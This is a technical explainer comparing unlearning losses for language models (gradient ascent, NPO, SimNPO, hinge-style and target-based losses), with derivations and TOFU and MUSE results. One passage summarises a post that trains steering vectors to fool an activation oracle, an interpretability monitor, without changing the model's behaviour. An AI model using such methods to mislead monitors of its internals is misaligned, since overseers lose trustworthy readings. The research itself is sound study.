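For a single unwanted reply, NPO's weight is one number that multiplies the whole gradient. With very small steps of plain gradient descent, the parameters therefore follow the same path as under gradient ascent, only more slowly. A steering vector trained only on the reply about Carmen Montenegro would pass through the same values under both losses, so when the reply reached a given probability, the damage on other prompts would be the same. Here NPO gives more time to stop. In the one-logit example, the probability stays between 0.05 and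 0.15 for 7.8 units of time, compared with 1.3 under gradient ascent.

When there are several replies to forget, NPO weights their gradients differently, so its training path separates from that of gradient ascent. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on a small classifier with 200 points to forget, NPO gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than gradient ascent, even without a retain term.

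### Long replies fade sooner

The ratio $r$ is computed over the whole reply, so it is the product of the ratios for the individual tokens. If a reply has 50 tokens and each one loses a tenth of its probability, $r$ is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, and at $\beta = 1$ the weight has already fallen to about 0.01. But if every token started at a probability of 0.9, each is now at 0.81, and a model that always picks the most likely token still produces the reply word for word.

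At $\beta = 0.1$ the weight in the same situation is 0.74, and it falls to 0.06 only once each token has lost half its probability. When the probability of every token in a reply falls by the same factor, the weight depends on that factor and on $\beta$ multiplied by the reply's length. A value of $\beta$ that suits one-word answers will therefore nearly stop training on a paragraph.

In practice, the tokens' probabilities fall at different rates. The gradient pushes each token down in proportion to $1 - p$, so a token with probability 0.84 gets eight times the push of one with probability 0.98, and the difference grows as its probability falls. A single token can then bring $r$ close to zero and end training on the whole reply. This protects common phrases such as "writes in the genre of", but the model may still be able to express the fact in other words.

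### The logarithmic half of the theorem

Zhang and colleagues' theorem on logistic regression, which gives a linear drift for gradient ascent, also covers NPO. Under the same assumptions and with a step size $\eta$ of at most 1, the weights after $t$ steps satisfy

$$C_1\sqrt{n}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{C_2\,\eta\, t}{n}+1\Big) \;\le\; \|\theta^{(t)} - \theta_{\text{init}}\|_{X^\top X} \;\le\; C_1\sqrt{n}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{C_3\,\eta\, t}{n}+1\Big),$$

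where $n$ is the number of forget examples and the constants depend on $\beta$ but not on $t$.

The proof bounds the weight from both sides. If an example's logit has fallen by $D$, its weight is at least one constant times $e^{-\beta D}$ and at most another. The fall therefore follows an equation of the form $dD/dt = Ce^{-\beta D}$, whose solution is

$$D = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta C t + 1).$$

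With $C = 1$, a fall of ten units takes about 22,000 units of time at $\beta = 1$ but only 17 at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with ten under a constant push. Zhang and colleagues describe NPO's progress towards collapse as exponentially slower than gradient ascent's. This is right in the long run for any fixed $\beta$, but with a small $\beta$, training can end before the benefit appears.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no predictions from a linear model, so it leaves out both the length effect and the way one output word displaces another. It also assumes plain gradient descent.

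### Adam and the fading weight

Most training runs use Adam or AdamW, which divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant therefore does not change the updates, as Zhang and colleagues note when they vary the weights of their loss terms. A weight that shrinks for every reply at once acts much like such a constant, so Adam could in principle cancel the effect of the shrinking.

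In a short run, Adam mostly doesn't scale the shrinking gradient back up to a full-size step. Forgetting 5 percent of TOFU's fictional authors takes about 60 steps, while Adam at its usual setting averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000. Suppose a gradient has size 1 for 30 steps and 0.01 for the next 30. At the end, the average of the squares is still about 0.5, and dividing the current gradient by the square root of that average gives a step about 1.4 percent of full size.

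A long run is different, because the average itself can shrink, by up to 0.1 percent per step. Its square root, which divides the step, shrinks by up to 0.05 percent. If the gradient fades more slowly than that, Adam restores the step to full size, and the reply's probability falls faster until the two rates match. At that point $r^\beta$ shrinks by 0.05 percent per step, so the reply's log-probability falls by about one unit every 2,000 steps at $\beta = 1$, or every 200 steps at $\beta = 0.1$. The drift would be linear again, though slow. (This is a derivation for a single parameter with a large enough learning rate, and no experiment here tests it.)

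A retain term counteracts Adam's tendency to scale the fading NPO gradient back up. Its gradients pass through the same parameters and keep Adam's running average of squared gradients large as the NPO gradient fades, so the NPO part of the update shrinks too.

### NPO on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat, with the same AdamW settings as their gradient-ascent runs. They tried it alone, with a retain term, and with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model on retained text. When the model had to forget 1 percent of the authors, all three versions reached near-perfect forget quality. At 5 percent, these versions were the only methods to pass the threshold of 0.05. At 10 percent, only NPO with a retain term passed it while keeping most of the model's utility.

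DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer was among the methods that failed. Models trained that way, or trained directly to give such replies, also tended to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

NPO's forget quality rose for several passes over the data and then levelled off, whereas gradient ascent's forget quality peaked and then collapsed. Both methods used a learning rate that fell towards zero over the last nine of the ten passes. That would help any method to settle, so the schedule alone doesn't explain the difference.

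Zhang and colleagues then tested forget sets much larger than those TOFU was designed for. With a retain term, NPO was the only method to pass when forgetting 20 or 30 percent of the authors. At 50 percent, its forget quality was about 0.001 with the default weights. Raising the retain weight to 5 for the 50 percent task, and to 12 for a 90 percent task, brought forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55 in both. For these larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting only on the questions from the standard 10 percent set, because those already had the paraphrases and wrong answers that the truth ratio requires.

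The retain term also affected forgetting. On the 10 percent task, increasing its weight from 0 to 2 raised both forget quality and utility, but increasing it from 2 to 5 raised utility and lowered forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact. The unlearned model then gives a fluent answer with the wrong details, like a model that never saw the author. That fits TOFU's definition of forgetting, but Gu and colleagues consider a fabricated replacement dishonest because it misleads a user more than admitting ignorance would.

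These results come from 2024 experiments on Llama-2, a 2023 model. They show how the losses ranked against each other on that model, but not how well unlearning works on current models.

### SimNPO

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trace several weaknesses of NPO to the reference model. NPO always pushes a reply's probability below where it started, even if the reply was already unlikely and needed little or no unlearning. The researchers also measured the weights NPO gives each reply's gradient during the first pass over TOFU's 5 percent set and found most of them near 1. NPO was therefore still behaving like gradient ascent, and the model lost more utility early on than with their alternative.

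The alternative, SimNPO, removes the reference and divides the log-probability by the reply's length $|y|$. If $q$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the loss and the weight on the gradient-ascent gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\gamma} q^{\beta}\big), \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^{\beta}}{1+q^{\beta}} \;\text{ for } \gamma = 0.$$

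The margin $\gamma$ delays the fading. Fan and colleagues set it to zero by default because larger values can make the model lose utility faster.

SimNPO in effect sets the reference probability in NPO's weight to 1, as if the original model had been certain of every token. Deleting the reference instead would leave a constant weight, which is gradient ascent again. A token that starts at probability 0.01 gets a first push of 0.99 from NPO and 0.02 from SimNPO, so SimNPO has little effect on text the model was already unlikely to write. Dividing by length removes the problem with long replies. When the probability of each of 50 tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.81, the weight, before dividing by 50, only drops from 0.95 to 0.90.

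Both changes have drawbacks. Without a reference model, SimNPO penalises any confident prediction, including an "of" that the model should predict confidently. And because the gradient still contains the factor $1-p$, the model is still slow to start unlearning memorised tokens.

On the 5 percent TOFU task with Llama-2-7B-chat, Fan and colleagues averaged results over five runs. NPO and SimNPO both included a retain term. The last column is the word overlap between the model's answers about retained authors and the correct answers.

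| Training | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent and retain term | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

NPO has almost the same utility as gradient ascent with a retain term, and its advantage is entirely in forget quality. The utility score also hides the fact that the model's overlap on the retained authors fell by half, even though the retain term included them. Some of NPO's answers about forgotten authors contained repeated text.

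The gap between 0.79 and 0.99 means less than it seems, because in both cases the test found no significant difference from the model that was never trained on the authors.

Fan and colleagues also split the forget set by answer length. NPO scored 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half, which they attribute to long answers being easier to unlearn. A simpler explanation is that the gradient of a reply's log-probability adds up over its tokens, so at equal weights a long answer gets more training than a short one. SimNPO divides by length, which would correct this imbalance.

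A synthetic experiment supports their case more directly, because it controls what the model has memorised. They trained a small GPT-2 on random walks through ten numbered states. The walks to keep moved among states 1 to 3, one group to forget moved among states 4 to 6, and the other moved among states 7 to 9. When one forget group had sequences of 5 steps and the other had sequences of 20, NPO damaged the retained walks more than SimNPO did for the same amount of forgetting on the short sequences. When the original model had never seen one of the forget groups, NPO unlearned the two groups more unevenly than SimNPO did, and risked unlearning the unseen group too much or the memorised group too little.

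On MUSE-News, where the model must forget BBC articles, the ranking of NPO and SimNPO depends on who ran the experiment. The table gives word overlap when the model is tested on the exact text of the forgotten articles, on questions about them, and on questions about articles it should keep. Every NPO and SimNPO run includes a retain term. The second set of figures comes from *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025).

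| Source | Training | Forgotten text | Forgotten facts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| | NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| | SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |
| | Never trained on the forget set | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Before unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 | 54.6 |
| | NPO | 0.0 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| | SimNPO | 35.3 | 53.0 | 45.8 |
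| | Never trained on the forget set | 19.8 | 31.7 | 55.3 |

In both sets, the model trained with NPO reproduced almost none of the exact wording, less than a model that had never seen the articles, but it kept much of the factual content. We would expect this if a few improbable words are enough to lower the weight. Testing only for the original sentence would miss the facts the model retained.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as needing no retain term. That is true of the loss itself, but Fan and colleagues' full method includes one.

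### Weights on single tokens

NPO gives each reply a single weight. Weighting each token separately changes the direction of training as well as its speed, so training follows a different path from gradient ascent even on a single reply.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* points out that the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so gradient ascent concentrates on tokens it has already suppressed. To correct this, the paper proposes weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's term by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight cancels the division, and training lowers the probability itself, which cannot go below zero.

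The weight has to stay fixed while the optimiser computes each gradient. If the gradient also passed through the weight, the loss would be $p\log p$, which is lowest at a probability of 0.37, so training would raise the probability of any token below that.

With $\alpha = 1$, the push on a token's logit is $p(1-p)$. It is largest at a probability of one half and small at both ends:

| Token's probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Weighted gradient ascent |
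|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 ("of") | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.84 ("Historical") | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

This profile suits suppression because it has little effect on the predictable words that unlikelihood loss penalises, and it stops pushing once the unwanted text is suppressed. The drawback is again a slow start on text the model has memorised almost perfectly.

To compare the two losses, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* measures at each step whether an update for forgetting also harms the model's performance on other text. It takes the dot product of the update's gradient with the gradient of the ordinary loss on that text, and a negative score means harm. On the 5 percent TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, the score for gradient ascent on the forget set dropped to about −350,000, and the score on retained text followed it closely. Under weighted gradient ascent,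 the harm to retained text was much smaller than the effect on the forget set. The paper attributes this to a form of early stopping and adds that plain gradient ascent can also do well if something limits how far it goes. It reports that none of the existing objectives it examined fully preserved the model's other performance.

Zhou and colleagues go further and suppress only selected words. To select them, they either ask GPT-4 to mark the words that carry the unwanted information, or hide each word in turn and have DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it. Words that DistilBERT guesses correctly count as general language and are not suppressed. In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro, this would probably suppress "Historical Fiction" but not "of".

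In Zhou and colleagues' 5 percent TOFU runs, plain NPO reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and restricting NPO to the marked words still reduced it by 74 percent. Both results are much worse than the 0.57 that Fan and colleagues reported for NPO on the same task, probably because their version had a retain term. Under the restricted loss, the model became worse at predicting the general words even though training no longer targeted them. Zhou and colleagues therefore added an ordinary training term on those words, which slowed the loss of utility.

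They blame the remaining damage on the softmax, because NPO, like gradient ascent, also pushes up the logits of other words. Their final loss keeps NPO's form and replaces the log-probabilities with raw logits:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta(z - z_{\text{ref}})}\big),$$

where $z$ is the unwanted word's logit, averaged over the marked words, and $z_{\text{ref}}$ its value in the original model. The gradient now acts on that logit alone, and a competitor such as "Romance" gets no direct push upwards. One weakness is that lowering every logit by the same amount would satisfy this loss without changing any probability.

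With this loss and the term on general words, the model kept about 70 percent of its utility when forgetting 10 percent of TOFU's authors, and had the best forget quality of the methods compared, on both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Results on MUSE-News were weaker. With a retain term, the model still scored 54.7 on facts from the forgotten articles, compared with 63.7 before unlearning.

### The charge that NPO is unbounded

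Gu and colleagues argue in an appendix that NPO has the same basic fault as gradient ascent. They write that once the unwanted text is much less likely than under the reference model, the loss is approximately $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$, which grows without limit as the text's probability $p$ falls.

This contradicts the formula for the loss, which they give correctly. When $r$ is small, $\log(1+r^\beta)$ is approximately $r^\beta$, so the loss is approximately $\frac{2}{\beta}r^\beta$ and goes to zero as $r$ does. With $\beta = 1$, a reference probability close to 1 and a current probability of one in a million, the NPO loss is 0.000002, while their approximation gives 13.8. If the approximation were right, minimising the loss would make the unwanted text more likely again. The loss also has a ceiling, about 1.4 in this example, because no probability can exceed one.

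Their second argument is sound. Like Zhou and colleagues, they point out that training can satisfy NPO by raising the probability of unrelated tokens, and a lower bound on the loss does not prevent that.

The models in the table were trained to forget hazardous biology. The MMLU column measures general knowledge, and random guessing would score 25 percent. The next column counts correct answers to questions about the world, and the last gives the percentage of prompts on which the model followed the instructions.

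| Model | Training | MMLU | World questions correct | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Before unlearning | 58.5 | 1,591 | 99.0 |
| | Gradient ascent and retain term | 42.6 | 53 | 0.0 |
| | NPO | 43.7 | 53 | 0.0 |
| | SimNPO | 49.5 | 1,332 | 95.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before unlearning | 63.8 | 1,720 | 100.0 |
| | Gradient ascent and retain term | 46.2 | 505 | 89.8 |
| | NPO | 50.6 | 519 | 76.4 |
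| | SimNPO | 55.8 | 39 | 0.8 |

NPO did about as much damage as gradient ascent on both models. SimNPO was far better on Zephyr and, apart from MMLU, far worse on Llama. Gu and colleagues downloaded the Zephyr versions of these models from a public repository and don't report $\beta$ or the number of training steps, so we can't tell from the table whether a different setting would have avoided the collapse.

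Zhou and colleagues' results on MUSE-News are similar. Without a retain term, NPO, SimNPO and their own loss all scored zero on the articles to keep, as gradient ascent did. MUSE-News has a much larger forget set than TOFU, and training on it can do a lot of harm before the weights on its passages fade. Long documents may add to the problem. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 1,000-token passage has a weight of about 0.00005 once each token has lost a tenth of its probability, but if all the passages fade together and there is no retain term, Adam may undo much of that fading by rescaling the updates.

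## Hinges, margins and losses with a target

A hinge loss trains on a token until the token meets a set condition, and then the loss's gradient becomes zero. The condition can be a fixed probability, a margin by which another token must lead, or the level found in a model that never saw the text. The gradients of unlikelihood loss and NPO shrink without reaching zero, so the logit never quite stops drifting. One group of researchers argues that most unlearning losses stop too soon, so a little further training brings the forgotten text back. Their remedy slows its return, but the smallest models they tested lost more than half of their measured utility.

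### A floor under the probability

The plainest hinge is gradient ascent with a floor $f$ under the token's probability:

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; \log p_u - \log f\big).$$

The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent above the floor and zero below it. With a floor of 0.01, the token in the one-logit example follows the gradient-ascent path until about time 16, when its logit reaches −4.6 and stops changing. From then on, the probability of the correct answer to the overlapping prompt stays at 0.86, whereas plain ascent brings it down to 0.09 by time 100.

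Each token also stops at its own time, so the engineer no longer has to find one stopping time that suits them all. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 reaches the floor at time 5.6, and one that starts at 0.99 reaches it at time 108. Memorised tokens still start slowly, because the floor has no effect until a token reaches it.

The floor has to apply to each token separately. If an engineer instead puts a floor of log 0.01 under the average log-probability of a six-word reply, and five of the words stay at a probability of 0.98, the sixth has to fall to about one in a trillion before the average reaches the floor. Gradient ascent tends to produce this kind of imbalance because it pushes hardest on the least probable word.

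In practice, training overshoots the floor because Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients. At its usual settings, the parameters continue for roughly nine more steps' worth of movement after the gradient vanishes. If a retain term later lifts the token back above the floor, the ascent resumes, so the token stays near the floor.

A more serious weakness is that the same floor applies to every token. In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro, a floor of 0.01 lets training push the probability of "of" down from 0.99 to 0.01, much as unlikelihood loss does. A better floor would differ by token, with 0.99 for "of" and perhaps 0.1 for "Historical". Setting such floors requires a model that never saw the text, or a good guess at what such a model would predict. The truncated ascent that did worse than plain ascent in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison used one floor for every token.

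### A stopping threshold for a steering vector

*Dreaming Vectors*, a LessWrong post, used a hinge to train steering vectors, although in the opposite direction. The experimenter worked with an activation oracle, a language model that someone has fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's internal activations. The training looked for a vector that made the oracle answer "Bird" when asked which group of animals the model was thinking about. The loss was

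$$\max(0,\; L - 0.01) \;+\; 5\,(\lVert v \rVert - 1)^2,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy on the wanted answer. The first term becomes zero once the oracle gives "Bird" a probability above 99 percent. The second keeps the vector's length near 1.

A threshold matters less when training toward a wanted token than when suppressing an unwanted one. Once the wanted token's probability reaches 99 percent, the gradient on its logit is only 0.01, so a hinge removes a gradient that was already small. When gradient ascent has lowered an unwanted token's probability to 1 percent, the gradient on its logit is 0.99 and still rising.

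The experimenter then added the vector to layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B at 300 times its trained length and asked for five animals. The steered model listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren. The experimenter estimated that most of the examples showed an effect only about 40 percent of the time. The loss did not limit what else a vector could change, and one vector, trained until the oracle's answer was that the user was a man, also made the model respond in Dutch.

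A second version of the loss limits this by adding a penalty on how far the vector moves the final-layer activations on a batch of neutral prompts. Among the vectors past the 99 percent threshold, the experimenter kept the one with the smallest such movement. For the bird vector, the movement fell from 52 to 1.5. The hinge makes this possible because once the first term is zero, the optimiser can use every further step to reduce the penalty, whereas a loss without a floor would keep competing with the penalty.

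However, the second bird vector no longer made Gemma name birds. The experimenter intended this, since the aim was to find vectors that fool the oracle without affecting the model. For suppression, the result suggests that a penalty on neutral prompts may also remove the intended effect unless the loss measures that effect in the steered model. The post mentions training a vector to lower a token's probability only as future work.

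### Inverted hinge loss

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* proposes inverted hinge loss, which suppresses the unwanted token by replacing it with the runner-up. If $p_u$ is the probability of the unwanted token and $p_s$ that of its strongest competitor, the loss is

$$\ell = 1 + p_u - p_s.$$

It lies between 0 and 2. In the toy vocabulary it starts at 1.73, since "Historical" has a probability of 0.84 and "Romance" 0.11.

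Applying the softmax derivatives used for unlikelihood loss to $p_u$ and $p_s$ gives the logit gradients

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p_u\,(1 - p_u + p_s) & \text{if } v = u,\\ -\,p_s\,(1 + p_u - p_s) & \text{if } v = s,\\ p_v\,(p_s - p_u) & \text{for every other token.} \end{cases}$$

In the toy vocabulary, the first step with the inverted hinge therefore lowers "Historical" in proportion to 0.23 and raises "Romance" and "Crime" in proportion to 0.20 and 0.03. The corresponding values for gradient ascent are 0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, so the inverted hinge gives the runner-up, "Romance", a larger share of the increase.

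The paper's main text gives the third line as $p_v(p_s - p_u - 1)$, which must be a misprint. Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, so the derivatives have to sum to zero, and with the extra −1 they don't. The paper's appendix derives the version without it. With the printed formula, other tokens would always gain, which contradicts the paper's argument that they stop gaining once the competitor has overtaken the unwanted token. With the correct formula, they gain while $p_u$ is larger than $p_s$ and lose after that.

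Despite its name, the loss has no flat region. An ordinary hinge loss for classifiers is $\max(0, 1 - m)$, where $m$ is the lead of the right answer over the wrong one, and it stays at zero once the lead exceeds 1. Here the lead is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, and the loss would be zero only if the competitor had all the probability.

When "Historical" is down to 0.01, with "Romance" at 0.72 and "Crime" at 0.27, the loss lowers the unwanted token with a force of only 0.02. But it still raises "Romance" with a force of 0.21 and lowers "Crime" with a force of 0.19, so nearly all of the training now makes the model more certain that Carmen Montenegro writes romance. If every logit can move freely, taking "Romance" from 0.73 to 0.99 takes about 52 units of time, compared with 4.5 under gradient ascent. Unlikelihood loss would have almost stopped changing the model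 by then, because its whole gradient shrinks with the probability of the unwanted token.

This drift towards a single replacement is slow, and early stopping can prevent most of it. The loss keeps changing the model after unlearning is done, so the engineer still has to choose when to stop. That choice matters less than it does under gradient ascent.

### Inverted hinge loss on GPT-Neo and TOFU

In the GPT-Neo experiments with LoRA adapters, inverted hinge loss did much less damage than gradient ascent. The setup was the same as before, with 32 passages to forget and a retain term on Wikipedia text. The table gives perplexity on general text after unlearning; lower is better.

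| Model | Before | LoRA, gradient ascent | LoRA, inverted hinge | LoRA, inverted hinge, Fisher start | All weights, inverted hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 17.8 | 129.4 | 32.9 | 24.0 | 18.1 |
| 1.3B | 11.5 | 31.8 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| 2.7B | 10.4 | 61.1 | 22.2 | 16.0 | 10.7 |

The "Fisher start" initialises the adapter with a low-rank part of each weight matrix that matters mainly for the forget texts. To find this part, the method compares Fisher information for the forget and retain texts. Fisher information measures how strongly the loss on a set of texts depends on each weight. The method then moves this part into the adapter, which leaves the model's output unchanged at first but lets training act directly on the weights most involved in the unwanted text.

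Adapters needed the Fisher initialisation. With the inverted hinge alone, the 1.3B model's adapter still guessed 44.6 percent of the tokens in the forget passages correctly after 20 passes, compared with about 30 percent for the runs that met the forgetting criterion. With the Fisher initialisation, it reached 29.6 percent in 13 passes. The initialisation also sped up gradient ascent, but in the two larger models it raised perplexity further, to 54.5 and 68.7.

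On TOFU, the inverted hinge preserved utility but usually failed to produce enough forgetting. With the Fisher start, Llama-2-7B's utility stayed between 0.61 and 0.65 in every run, compared with 0.63 for the original model, and Phi-1.5's stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, compared with 0.52. But only two of the 24 combinations of model, forget-set size and adapter rank reached the forget-quality threshold of 0.05. The next table shows the runs in which Llama-2-7B had to forget 10 percent of the authors. Overlap is word overlap with the correct answers, as before.

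| Adapter rank | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

At the higher ranks the model forgot too much. A model never trained on text about an author still answers in the right form, and its answers contain 40 percent of the reference wording, through words from the question and common phrases. After unlearning, the overlap was only 0.04. The paper compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it, and leaves the question of when to stop training to future work. A loss with a truly flat region at the right level would help with this.

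The paper also claims that choosing the next most likely token keeps the output fluent. Perplexity on general text supports this for unrelated prompts, but it doesn't measure what the model writes about the forgotten authors. The overlaps of 0.04 give reason to doubt that those answers are still fluent.

### JensUn and a fixed replacement

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model only to avoid its old answer leaves the new one undefined, so the model tends to output random tokens or invented facts. Their method, JensUn, instead trains the model towards a fixed replacement, the words "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the original answer.

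The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions and the target. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

Each distribution is compared only with an average that includes it, so neither term can blow up when the other distribution gives a token almost no probability. If the target puts all its probability on one token and the model gives that token a probability of $q$, the divergence works out as

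$$\log 2 + \tfrac12\big[\,q\log q - (1+q)\log(1+q)\,\big],$$

which runs from 0.69 when $q = 0$ to zero when $q = 1$. Ordinary training towards the same words is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence, which is $-\log q$ and has no upper limit.

Singh and colleagues argue that the size of the gradient at the start matters more than the bound. They calculate the total size of the gradient across all the logits as $2(1-q)$ for the KL divergence and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

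| Probability of the target token | Push, KL | Push, Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.00 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Before training, the model gives "No idea" almost no probability as an answer to a factual question, so the gradient of the KL loss starts near its maximum. The gradient of the retain loss starts at zero, because that loss compares the model's predictions with those of the original model, and at first they are identical. Singh and colleagues think this imbalance causes large early changes that damage the model, and their measurements fit this explanation. Under the KL loss, the forget gradients were large at first, and the model's win rate dropped and never recovered when its responses were compared with the original model's. Under JensUn, the forget and retain gradients stayed similar in size, and the win rate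 held steady.

The explanation is probably incomplete. Adam rescales gradients, so its first step is about equally large whether the gradient is 2 or 0.00001. If the runs used Adam or a similar optimizer, a small initial gradient would not by itself keep the first changes small. The retain gradient could still correct those changes if it soon grew to a size similar to the forget gradient's, but not if it stayed much smaller.

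JensUn did well on Singh and colleagues' own tests, in which they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget less prominent facts they had collected. They rephrased each question 15 ways, also placed unrelated questions and answers before it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version. JensUn reduced this worst-case accuracy to 0 percent and kept the quality of other responses closest to the original model's. After 400 unlearning steps, fine-tuning on unrelated topics or on the retain set brought back little of the forgotten material. Training on part of the forget set revealed little or none of the rest, and reducing the weights to 8-bit or 4-bit precision revealed little or none of the forgotten facts.

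These tests are stricter than most. Singh and colleagues report that, on their dataset, the measured accuracy of unlearned models was up to 43 percent higher with the worst-case method than with a single question. They also replaced ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score that most unlearning papers use, with a language model that judges whether an answer is correct. In 360 cases that people had also judged, the language model agreed closely with the human judgments, while ROUGE-L agreed poorly.

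The loss on a fixed refusal trains the model to predict the refusal's first word after the question, and each later word after the refusal's earlier words. It never trains the model on what follows "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of", so if a user supplies that opening, only generalisation can prevent the model from completing it with the unwanted text. Unlikelihood loss and gradient ascent on the original sentence do train the model on what follows that opening.

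### The margin cliff

All of these losses stop or fade somewhere, and Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, measured where. They used the answer margin, which is the log-probability of the unwanted token minus that of its strongest competitor:

$$m = \log p_u - \log p_s = z_u - z_s.$$

The margin is the difference between two logits, because the softmax normaliser cancels. The margin between "Historical" and "Romance" starts at 2. The model would choose the unwanted token while the margin is positive and another token once it is negative. The margin becomes more negative as the model grows more confident in the alternative. The unwanted token's log-probability alone can't distinguish a model that has spread its probability over many tokens from one that is confidently wrong.

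Most words in an answer are easy to predict, so averaging the margin over all of them would hide the forgotten facts. Yin and colleagues measure the margin only at the position in each answer where the model's entropy is highest, then subtract the average margin of a model that never trained on the forget set. A positive difference means that training stopped before the forgotten text became as unlikely as it is in that model.

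They tested 14 methods on Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, training the models to forget 10 percent of TOFU's authors. Three of the methods were gradient-based, including gradient ascent with a retain term. Nine were NPO and its relatives, and the other two, JensUn and UNDIAL, train towards a target. UNDIAL's target is the original model's predictions with the unwanted token's logit lowered. The table gives the average margins for some of the methods.

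| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and retain term | −2.3 | −1.6 | −5.4 |
| NPO | −2.0 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| SimNPO | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| JensUn | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Never trained on the forget set | −4.0 | −4.2 | −4.9 |

In the 1B reference model, which never saw the authors, the true token was typically about 55 times less likely than its strongest competitor. In the unlearned 1B models, it was 1.2 to 10 times less likely. The margin stayed above the reference in 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size, a pattern that Yin and colleagues call the margin cliff. The exception was gradient ascent with a retain term on the 8B model, which had lost most of its general ability.

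Yin and colleagues attribute the cliff to the fading of the losses. Once a token is unlikely, a fading loss hardly pushes on it. The retain term still pushes the other way, because forgotten and retained answers share a lot of wording. About 44 percent of the word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set. Training settles where the two pushes balance, above the reference. The researchers think longer training with the same loss wouldn't help, because the balance point would be the same.

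They also prove a theorem, but its main step is a simple inequality. The strongest competitor can't have more than the probability that the unwanted token leaves over, so

$$m \;\ge\; \log\frac{p_u}{1-p_u}.$$

If the average of the right-hand side stays above the reference margin, so does the average margin. The theorem assumes that the retain term keeps the right-hand average that high. Yin and colleagues checked this assumption on the trained models, and it held in 34 of 42 cases. They had already measured the margin directly in those cases, so the proof adds little to the observation.

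The explanation also covers only part of the evidence. By Yin and colleagues' own analysis, four of the 14 methods, including gradient ascent with a retain term, have gradients that don't fade as the token becomes unlikely. These four mostly stopped in the same band as the others, so fading can't be what stopped them. A strong retain term or a short training run could hold back any of the 14.

The margin does predict how much forgotten material a model recovers with further training. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 examples from the forget set and measured how well it answered questions about the rest. Models with higher margins recovered more. For the 14 unlearned 1B models alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.64 between margin and recovery.

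### Margin Calibration

Yin and colleagues' remedy, Margin Calibration, is a hinge with a separate stopping level for every token. The level is the margin $m_{\text{ref}}$ that the same token has in the model that never saw the forget set. For each token of each forgotten answer, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\!\Big(1 + e^{\kappa (m - m_{\text{ref}})}\Big), \qquad \kappa = 5.$$

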